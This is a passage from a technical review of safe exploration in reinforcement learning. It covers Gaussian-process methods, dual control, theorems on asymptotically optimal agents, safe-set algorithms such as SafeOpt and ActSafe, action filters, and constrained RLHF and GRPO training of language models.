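| Pendulum | SAMBA | 1,600 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Pendulum | No exploration term | 1,800 | 20 | 1,700 |
| Pendulum | Constrained PPO | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 1,700 |
| Double pendulum | SAMBA | 5,000 | 54 | 850 |
| Double pendulum | No exploration term | 6,000 | 62 | 1,200 |
| Double pendulum | Constrained PPO | 1,000,000 | 68,000 | 1,000 |
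| Robot arm | SAMBA | 5,000 | 230 | 1,200 |
| Robot arm | No exploration term | 5,000 | 370 | 1,400 |
| Robot arm | Constrained PPO | 1,000,000 | 290,000 | 1,500 |

Nearly all of the saving in samples comes from the Gaussian process, since the version without an exploration term needs almost as few samples. The exploration term has a smaller benefit, cutting the safety cost of training by between 13% and 50%. None of these agents is safe in the everyday sense, since even SAMBA's trained policies spent between 8.5% and 15% of their steps in the unsafe region.

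In a further test on the two harder tasks, SAMBA met its CVaR limit on both, while the version without the exploration term met it on neither. However, SAMBA's return on the robot arm was −2.27, the lowest of any method, compared with −0.57 without the exploration term. Some of SAMBA's extra safety may have come from doing the task less well.

### Exploring along the edge of the known

In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) build a preference for moderate uncertainty into the reward. They train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it, so that engineers can test it thoroughly before it collects real data. The designer picks a target level of uncertainty below the point where the simulator becomes dangerously wrong. The agent earns a reward for moving towards greater uncertainty until it reaches the target, above which the sign reverses and it is rewarded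 for moving back.

An agent with a simple bonus for being near the edge may find one high-scoring spot and "park" there. A bonus that shrinks as the agent learns would eventually move it on, but a frozen policy doesn't learn. The reward for moving towards the target level doesn't help either, because it adds up to zero along any path that stays at that level. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore add a reward for moving along the edge. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent went up to the uncertain region, travelled around its boundary and still headed for its goal.

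The researchers wrote the uncertainty function by hand, so the test left out the hardest part. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate this function and ensure it never understates the simulator's error. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a stricter approach and lets the agent gather information only within a safe set.

### Caution and probing in dual control

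Control engineers met the same conflict decades earlier. In 1960 and 1961, Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for a controller whose actions both steer a system and reveal how it works. His ideal controller is the exact Bayes-adaptive planner described earlier, applied to a physical system. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty with a system that has one unknown number. In a simplified version of it,

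new offset = old offset + b · u + noise

Here the offset is a robot's distance from the line it should follow, u is the steering action, and b is the unknown effect of steering, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The aim is to make the expected squared offset as small as possible. A controller that treats the mean as the truth picks u = −offset/μ. A controller that allows for its uncertainty picks

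u = −offset · μ / (μ² + σ²)

which shrinks as σ grows. The table shows both for an offset of 1, a mean of 1 and noise with variance 1.

| σ | Cautious action | Information from the cautious action (nats) | Information from the full correction, u = −1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 2.31 |

The cautious action is best for a single step. At σ = 3, it gives an expected squared offset of 1.9, compared with 2.0 if the robot does nothing and 10 with the full correction. But the cautious robot learns almost nothing, so it faces nearly the same uncertainty at the next step and again does almost nothing. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The conflict between caution and learning is unavoidable here because σ²u² both adds to the expected squared offset and determines how informative the action is.

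A controller has a reason to probe only if it plans at least two steps ahead, so that it can use what it learns. Even for this small system, the two-step problem has no exact formula, so Klenske and Hennig estimated the best action by random sampling. Bar-Shalom and Tse derived an approximation with separate terms for caution and probing, which lets a designer weigh the benefit of an experiment against its cost. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an exact solution for linear systems with a single input, under the worst-case disturbances and unknown parameters. The controller adds random probing only until it has enough data.

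Dual control usually assumes that later good performance can offset an error. The conflict is more serious when a single mistake cannot be undone.

### Why a guarantee of optimality can be fatal

Many theorems about exploration assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hao and Lattimore's agent, for example, starts afresh in every episode, so the worst action costs it no more than one episode's reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without that assumption. Their argument has three premises:

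1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate. This means that its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from wherever it then is.
2. In its actual environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.
3. The agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would destroy it with a probability of at least ε.

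Suppose the agent tries some plan n times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps arising. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the next try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second, it passes up maximal reward forever and, by the second premise, earns noticeably less than the maximum, which contradicts the first premise. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often, including the one that might destroy it.

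The chance of surviving n such tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The researchers conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which they call incapacitation.

A shrinking information bonus doesn't avoid this result. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. The theorem covers Inq even though Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero. For comparison, an agent that tries a plan with probability 1/t at step t tries it about 14 times in the first million steps, but infinitely often in the long run.

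One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought flying was unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will come to harm, so a robot with a working life of ten years might never reach that point. Incapacitation may also be harmless, as when the owner puts a rail along the ramp and the robot can no longer drive off the edge. Cohen and colleagues accept that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. The first premise is the most doubtful, because few designers need a guarantee that covers a world in which the next jump brings endless reward.

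### Weaker guarantees and mentors

One reply is to give up that guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects exploring to bring more reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring, and if the rewards begin at step 200, it never finds out. The researchers consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

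Another approach is to leave exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy that the designer trusts. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

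Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, however, because it can still generalise badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

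Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that weakness. Their agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover, for example, 95% of its belief, and picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. This is like giving uncertainty a negative weight and leaving exploration to the mentor. The agent again matches the mentor in the limit. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one the designers never thought to specify. However, the required calculations are intractable.

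Both guarantees describe the agent's performance from whatever situation it ends up in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to this standard because an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as a success if it then does as well as it can. They instead measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the start. No agent can do well on that measure without help. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent has no way to know which to choose.

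Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that its average regret per step and its rate of asking can both fall to zero, even when mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same state twice. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states, and the agent needs much more experience when similarity depends on many features. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

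## Exploring only among policies believed safe

A designer can use safety as a filter instead of weighing it against information. The agent works out which policies it can certify as staying within the cost limit d, called the safe set, and looks for information only among those. In a weighted sum, a bonus for uncertainty can cancel a penalty for it, as the previous section showed, but a filter excludes any policy that fails the safety test, however large its bonus.

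In the delivery-robot example, even a safety multiplier of λ = 10 allowed the hard swerve, with its 20% chance of a fall, once the information weight β was above 5. If the designer instead forbids any action with a fall probability above 0.05, the robot never swerves, whatever β is. β then only determines whether the robot drives on or probes gently, and the robot probes if β is above 0.5.

This example assumes the robot already knows the fall probabilities. Most agents have to learn them while staying within the limit.

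### How a safe set grows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) solves a simpler version of this problem, in which an algorithm tests one setting at a time. One of its applications is therapy for spinal cord injuries, where clinicians look for the pattern of electrical stimulation that produces the most muscle activity. A bad pattern can be painful, so every pattern they try should score above a safety threshold.

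Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. A Gaussian process supplies a confidence interval for every setting's score, and the designer supplies a number L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval for a safe setting x, then another setting x′ is also safe when

ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

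The same rule works for a safety cost with the signs reversed. Suppose the delivery robot could take a short cut up a six-metre ramp, its limit is a 5% risk of a fall per trip, and each further metre adds at most one percentage point of risk. The designer has certified one-metre trips. After 75 of these without a fall, their risk is at most 4% with 95% confidence, which is low enough to certify two-metre trips. After 150 one-metre trips without a fall, the bound is 2%, which is low enough to certify four-metre trips. A hundred four-metre trips without a fall then give a bound of 3%, which is low enough to certify the whole ramp.

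None of those 250 trips delivers a parcel, because the robot turns back before the top. An agent that seeks only task reward would never make them, even if it were optimistic about uncertain rewards, because climbing partway can't earn any reward. It would keep taking the long way round and never certify the short cut as safe. The robot therefore has to enlarge the safe set on purpose.

SafeOpt chooses its next test from settings in the safe set that could still turn out to be the best, and from those where a score at the top of the confidence interval would let it classify a new setting as safe. It tests whichever of these has the widest interval, so it needs no weight to balance finding the best setting against enlarging the safe set.

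Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that picks the safe setting with the highest plausible score. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable score, because the other rule sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. With real film ratings, SafeOpt reached only slightly more films than the other rule. Both rules rarely made unsafe choices with the film ratings or with data from rats with spinal injuries, while an upper-confidence rule without a safety filter soon did.

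SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the settings it can reach through a chain of settings certified as safe. Suppose a robot is steady at low and high speeds but shakes its load loose at the speeds between. Starting from low speeds, SafeOpt would never reach the high ones, even if they were the best. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best reachable setting, since no algorithm with the same knowledge could certify the unreachable ones as safe.

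### ActSafe

SafeOpt and its successors keep an explicit record of the safe set, which is practical only for policies with a few adjustable numbers. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning with neural networks, including policies with 750,000 parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to all its data. The model gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. Any dynamics within κ standard deviations of the predictions count as plausible.
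2. A policy belongs to the safe set if its expected cost is at most d under the worst plausible dynamics.
3. In an exploration stage, the agent repeatedly runs the safe policy whose path has the largest total σ, and updates the model with the results. It ignores task reward.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, a task stage begins. The agent now runs the safe policy with the highest task reward.

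The exploration stage uses the method that Sukhija and colleagues published in 2023 for learning a system's whole dynamics, but restricts it to the safe set. As σ shrinks, the worst plausible cost of each policy falls and more policies qualify. For example, a policy with a predicted cost of 0.03 and an allowance of 0.04 for uncertainty has a worst plausible cost of 0.07, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. If exploration halves the allowance, the total falls to 0.05 and the policy qualifies.

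As and colleagues prove two results for an idealised version of the algorithm. With high probability, the policy in every episode stays within the cost limit. After enough episodes of exploration, the agent can also choose a policy whose task reward is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The proof assumes that

- the designer knows at least one safe policy at the start
- the dynamics and the cost change smoothly with the state and action, and the noise is Gaussian
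- the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay within the model's bounds everywhere and throughout training

Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy that satisfies the theorem can still have accidents. As with SafeOpt, a much better policy may exist outside the reachable safe set.

The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the requirement by at least 64. For a system with one state dimension, ten steps per episode, and rewards, costs and uncertainties of at most 1, the formula requires at least 46 million episodes to come within 1 unit of the best return after a single enlargement of the safe set. Like the regret bounds for information-directed sampling, the formula shows that the method eventually works but does not reliably indicate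 how long it will take.

### What the experiments found

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes to model a pendulum, which had a speed limit, and a pole hinged to a cart, which had to stay near the centre of its track. After ten episodes of exploration, the agent used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, whereas a version that used only the model's average prediction and the 2023 method without a filter were both unsafe. However, ActSafe's caution reduced its task reward below that of both alternatives.

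In this version, the filter is a large penalty on the amount by which the pessimistic cost exceeds the limit. Unlike an ordinary safety multiplier, it applies to the worst of several simulated outcomes and is zero for policies within the limit.

For tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network can't certify that a policy is safe, so they gave every method a warm-up without safety enforcement for the first 200,000 of the 5 million training steps (4%). The warm-up stands in for data that an engineer might collect under supervision. The guarantee that every policy is safe therefore doesn't apply to the image experiments, even loosely, until the warm-up ends.

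The main comparison used Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode and ten runs per method. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit much less than three earlier methods. It earned slightly less task reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which has no exploration stage.

The exploration stage mattered more when task reward was rare. On three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only task reward, and it exceeded the limit only once. On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards and a penalty for large movements, only ActSafe and an agent with an uncertainty bonus learned anything useful, and ActSafe did better.

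After a million steps of exploration on the same task, ActSafe had learned enough to solve it. The 2023 method without a filter had not, though it succeeded with 1.25 million steps. It took longer, according to As and colleagues, because the unfiltered agent also explored the unsafe part of the track, where there was nothing useful for the task. A safety limit can therefore speed up learning when it rules out places that don't matter for the task.

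In a further test, the researchers changed the motors and the floor friction partway through training, and agents without pessimism didn't always stay safe. In another, they enforced the limit with an adjustable multiplier instead of a logarithmic barrier, and ActSafe did not stay within it throughout training.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for a barrier method of this kind. The algorithm limits each update to at most half of the margin the agent can be confident it has. With high probability, every policy the agent tries stays within all its limits. The permitted chance of failure adds up over updates, so allowing a 1 in 100,000 chance in each of 1,000 updates gives an overall guarantee of 99%.

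### Whether the new settings are easier to choose

In the theoretical form of ActSafe, the designer chooses the cost limit, the confidence level and the length of the exploration stage, and there is no β or λ to set.

The cost limit is the easiest to choose, because it is measured in accidents or some other harm that the designer can picture. Methods that adjust a multiplier need the same limit, so choosing it isn't extra work.

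A designer who accepts, say, a 5% chance that the guarantee fails must still convert that confidence level into κ, the width of the algorithm's confidence intervals. The conversion requires knowledge of how complicated the unknown function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes SafeOpt's guarantee as conditional on correct parameters, including a known upper bound on how fast the function can change.

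The formulas are also very cautious. SafeOpt's proof uses

κ² = 2B + 300 · γ · ln³(t/δ)

where B bounds the function's complexity, γ is the most information that t tests could provide, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. After ten tests, with γ at 1 nat and δ at 5%, κ is at least 211. Intervals of 211 standard deviations on each side would certify almost nothing, so a designer who wants the safe set to grow has to use narrower ones and give up the formal guarantee. In ActSafe's neural version, the agent adds a multiple of σ to the cost, and the researchers tune the multiple by hand. The confidence level has then become another weight.

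The length of the exploration stage is no easier to choose than β. The right length depends on how much the agent still has to learn and how long it will use what it learns, which also determine the value of a nat of information. In the cart-and-pole test, the unfiltered agent failed when its exploration stage was only 20% shorter than one that worked.

However, if the safety test is sound, a stage that is too long or too short reduces only task reward, while a β that is too large in a weighted sum can cause accidents. The trade-off remains, but the filter separates the choices that affect safety (d and κ) from the stage length, which affects only how well the agent learns its task. This helps a designer who is unsure how much exploration a task needs.

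In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also try to remove the fixed stage. They argue that pure exploration sacrifices early task reward, and that methods with a bonus, like that of Wendl and colleagues, are sensitive to the bonus's weight. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest task reward among those that encounter enough model uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward overall is already informative enough, the agent follows it, so it explores only when it needs to. The designer has to choose how much uncertainty is enough.

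A minimum information requirement eventually becomes impossible to meet, as it did for the robot with the loose wheel. Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy, and that it stays within the cost limit until then with high probability.

The agent tests whether a policy is safe by sampling possible dynamics from its model and checking that the policy meets a slightly stricter limit under all of them. The proof depends on having enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. With a complexity bound of B = 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 162 samples when the state has two dimensions and more than a billion when it has ten. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't hold with so few samples.

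### Filters on single actions

A filter can also check individual actions. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent into a learner, which pursues reward freely, and a guardian, which replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The agent stores only the executed actions, and it considers only permitted actions when it estimates the value of a state. Cai and colleagues prove that value learning with this restriction converges to the best value that permitted actions can achieve.

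They tested the method on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, plus a set of recorded games. Its average normalised score was 3.02, 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combine recorded and new data. Part of the gain comes from how the method mixes the two kinds of data. The designer also has to supply the rule that defines which actions are permitted, so the guardian enforces only the safety knowledge it is given.

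According to As and colleagues, filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". One reason is that a filter can give many proposed actions the same effect. Suppose a robot's steering ranges from −1 to 1 and the filter allows nothing above 0.3. If the learner proposes values uniformly at random, the filter changes 35% of them to exactly 0.3, the edge of what it allows. The learner then can't distinguish the effect of proposing 0.4 from that of proposing 0.9.

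Markgraf and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Aliasing does more harm when the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the policy than when it treats the filter as part of the environment. With a suitable remedy, such as a penalty related to the filter's corrections, treating the filter as part of the policy can work as well as the alternative or better. The penalty again requires a weight set by hand, but the filter still blocks the same actions if that weight is wrong.

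A filter can also block actions that would make the agent safer. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in ATACOM, a safety layer for robots. Near a boundary, ATACOM shrinks movement towards or away from the boundary, but not movement along it. A robot near a wall therefore has trouble moving away, which slows learning, especially early in training.

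Their version calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each boundary, and ignores any boundary the action would move it away from. The change alters only safe actions, so it keeps the original guarantee, which requires accurate models of the robot and its limits. In simulated tasks that included air hockey and flying a quadrotor, the robots learned much faster and sometimes performed better in the end.

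A filter can also help exploration. Pham and colleagues trained theirs on examples of actions a robot could and couldn't recover from, such as braking in time or too late. In obstacle-avoidance tasks, agents with this filter earned more reward in fewer rounds of training. The objection is therefore strongest against a fixed filter that excludes the best policy. Better handling of corrections can't fix that problem, because the agent never collects the evidence that would justify relaxing the filter. ActSafe's exploration stage is meant to collect that evidence.

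Filters that step in only when danger is near may also act too late. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which uses such a filter to hand control to a recovery policy, reports an average of 164 falls per run in tests on a simulated running robot. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action raised the average to 388, and doubling the noise raised it to 1,659.

### How much data safety costs

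A filter could slow learning because it leaves the agent with fewer ways to collect data. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) calculated the size of this effect for reward-free learning, in which an agent explores without any task reward and only later receives a task.

Their method starts with a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a known margin m. The agent follows the baseline until it can predict its cost accurately. It then repeatedly picks the policy with the greatest model uncertainty among those whose estimated cost, plus the possible error, is within the limit. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed is at most proportional to

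without a limit: H · S² · A / ε²

with a limit: (H · S² · A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/m²)

apart from logarithmic terms. Here ε is the permitted shortfall in task reward, and Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Both bounds grow in the same way with the size of the environment and the required accuracy, which is why the title says "nearly no" additional cost.

The constant factor can still be large. Suppose the highest possible cost per episode is 1, the limit is 0.1, the baseline policy has a cost of 0.05 and the safest policy has a cost of 0. With ε = 0.01, the bound with a limit is 104 times the bound without one. It is even larger if the later task has a different safety limit. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

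The result also depends on the limit applying to the average cost. Suppose a dangerous policy has a cost of 1. An agent that follows it in one episode in 20 and the baseline in the other 19 has an expected cost of 0.0975, which is within the limit. The proof uses mixtures like this one to show that exploring within the limit also teaches the agent about policies that exceed it. SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap this way, because every setting it tries has to be safe.

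Huang and colleagues give two motivating examples, a mobile phone network with a limit on power consumption and a self-driving car. The result suits the network better, since occasionally exceeding the limit does little harm, whereas a passenger would not accept one dangerous trip in 20.

### Tests on real robots

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation. Earlier safe-set methods cited by As and colleagues worked on real systems, including one that tuned the controllers of legged robots, but those methods adjusted only a few settings. Magliano and colleagues report that the original ATACOM was used to fine-tune policies on a real air-hockey robot, but they tested their own version only in simulation.

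Vignola and colleagues went further by testing their method on a physical robot. The method combines a learned model, a requirement to gather information and a cost limit, and it explored safely and efficiently while it learned. However, the formal guarantee covers Gaussian process models, while the version for larger problems relies on neural ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates may be wrong.

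## Reward, information and safety cost in language-model training

A language model is a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers usually score an answer only when it is complete. The task reward is a helpfulness score from another model or a check that the answer is correct, and the safety cost is a harm score from a third model. Information matters when the model can search the web or question the user before it answers.

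Most of this training also penalises the model for moving away from the original model π₀. The penalty is a KL divergence, and it contains an exploration bonus:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average log-probability of π's answers under π₀

Training therefore rewards the model for keeping its answers varied, as long as the original model gives them a reasonable probability. Like any bonus for policy entropy, this one doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

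### Safe RLHF and the objection to its multiplier

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, with positive costs for unsafe answers. The language model then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost, and dual ascent adjusts the safety multiplier λ during training.

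Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that this guarantees the limit only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model's successive versions isn't feasible. The delivery robot had the same problem when it alternated one swerve with five gentle probes. Their alternative fixes λ and charges only for cost above the limit:

maximise R(π) − λ · max(0, C(π) − d)

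With the ordinary penalty, every mixture of the robot's two probes scored the same at the right λ. This penalty makes swerving exactly one time in six the best policy for any λ above 4/3, if the robot can adjust that probability gradually. Extra swerves carry no penalty up to the limit, and beyond it the penalty outweighs what they gain.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 100. The proof assumes rewards are never negative. If they can fall to −R_max, the required λ doubles.

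The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. C(π) is still an average over prompts, so a model can meet the limit while answering a few prompts dangerously. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer.

A reply to the objection about averaging over training comes from the KL penalty. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that if the penalty has weight τ, the best policy for a given λ is

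π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp((r − λc)/τ)

where r and c are the answer's reward and cost. Average cost never rises as λ rises, and when the limit affects behaviour, the best policy at the right λ meets it exactly. No averaging over training is necessary.

For example, suppose a model can give a frank answer with a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.20, or a guarded one with a reward of 0.8 and no cost. The original model is equally likely to give either, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. Without a KL penalty, the two answers tie at λ = 1, and a slight change in λ switches the model completely from one to the other. With a KL penalty of weight τ = 0.1, the model gives the frank answer a quarter of the time at λ = 1.55, which meets the limit. At λ = 1.50, the average cost is 0.054, only slightly over the limit. The KL penalty makes swings in λ during training less harmful, though it doesn't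 stop them.

### Whether the cost model measures harm

Pandit and colleagues also criticise how Safe RLHF learns its costs. When people compare two harmless answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful, which pushes its cost up. In their example, this gives a harmless answer a positive cost, when it should be negative, once there are about five answers to compare. They assume that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, while the number of safety labels grows only in proportion to the number of answers. But the Safe RLHF training objective, as they write it elsewhere in the paper, includes both answers' labels in every comparison. With those labels included, the same calculation gives the harmless answer a cost of −0.45, which has the correct sign.

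Tests by Pandit and colleagues are better evidence of a problem with Safe RLHF's cost model. Experts confirmed that at least 714 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model were safe, but the cost model marked only 94 as safe. It rejected, for example, an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. They trained a replacement on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without using comparisons between answers.

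In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the model trained with the new cost model and the fixed penalty beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 677 times and lost 455 times. On helpfulness, it won 602 times and lost 503. Because the cost model and the penalty both changed, these results don't show how much the penalty contributed. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the safety scores came from the same cost model used to train the new model, so this gap is less convincing than the human comparisons.

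The fixed penalty still needs tuning. At λ = 30, every answer scored as safe, but many harmless answers became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

### Applying the multiplier when the model answers

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply λ to its finished answers. Their method, LARA, first samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts. It uses the formula above to estimate the average cost at any λ, then runs a binary search for the λ at which that cost equals the limit. For each new prompt, the model writes several answers and LARA returns the one with the highest r − λc. A developer can therefore change the limit without retraining the model, but every reply takes more computation.

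They tested this on 1,024 prompts with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, for which the search gave λ = 0.6. With λ at zero, the selected answers were very harmful, while λ = 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. LARA had the best trade-off among methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which trains the model with an adjustable multiplier, had the best overall despite the weakness of its guarantee. The comparison didn't include the fixed-penalty method.

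These results depend on the judge. The scores came from specialised reward and cost models released by the team behind the Safe RLHF data, and these models may favour methods trained in a similar way. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, which would hide any trade-off between them.

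LARA's λ controls the average cost, so a very helpful answer can be chosen despite a high cost. Pandit and colleagues also propose a selection method that penalises each candidate only for its own cost above the threshold. If at least one candidate's cost is below the threshold and λ is large enough, the selected answer's cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. With ten candidates, more than 90% of the selected answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. This limit applies to each selected answer rather than to the average, but it is only as reliable as the cost model.

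### How group normalisation changes the weights

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a critic network, but the balance between reward and cost then depends on whether developers combine the two before or after normalising.

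In a constructed example, a model writes four answers to a prompt and λ is 0.2. The most helpful answer is harmful. One method subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and then normalises the result. The other normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.2 · cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
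| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.00 | +1.07 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

The harmful answer becomes less likely under the first method and more likely under the second, although λ is the same.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the difference. If the algorithm combines first, each quantity's effective weight is

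chosen weight × standard deviation of that quantity / standard deviation of the combined score

In this group, the standard deviations are 0.071 for reward, 0.433 for cost and 0.05 for the combined score. Reward therefore has an effective weight of 1.41 and cost has 1.73, so the ratio of cost to reward is 1.22 instead of 0.2. If the rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the costs stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.17.

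Changing λ also changes the denominator. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 in the original group reduces the effective weight on cost from 1.73 to 1.15 and the weight on reward from 1.41 to 0.19. The harmful answer still becomes less attractive relative to the others, but the size of the change is hard to predict, so λ is difficult to adjust automatically. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise first, so that the weights stay as chosen.

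Normalising first has a drawback for designers who set λ by hand. If λ = 0.2 means that a harmful answer is as bad as losing 0.2 units of helpfulness, combining first ranks the four answers correctly and normalising first does not. After separate normalisation, λ is the penalty for one standard deviation of cost, and it must exceed about 0.82 to discourage the harmful answer. This matters less when training adjusts λ to meet a limit, because λ can then rise as far as necessary.

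Neither order helps when every answer in a group is equally harmful. The costs are then equal, so subtracting their average leaves zero, and the group provides no information about how to reduce harm, however high λ is.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders on several tasks. In a small grid with lava tiles and a 1% limit on stepping in lava, combining first reduced the rate almost to zero even though λ was small. Normalising first let the agent use the permitted 1%, and its results varied less between runs. With a vision-language model that plans a car's path, normalising first kept the car on drivable ground in 92.8% of ordinary scenes and combining first did so in 88.7%, both below the 99% target.

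They also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as a constraint. The seven-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right when the algorithm normalised the reward and constraint separately before combining them, and 73.1% when it combined them first. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic instead of group normalisation, got 89.1% right but gave longer answers. Separate normalisation thus mostly fixes a problem that GRPO introduced, though it also avoids the need to train a critic.

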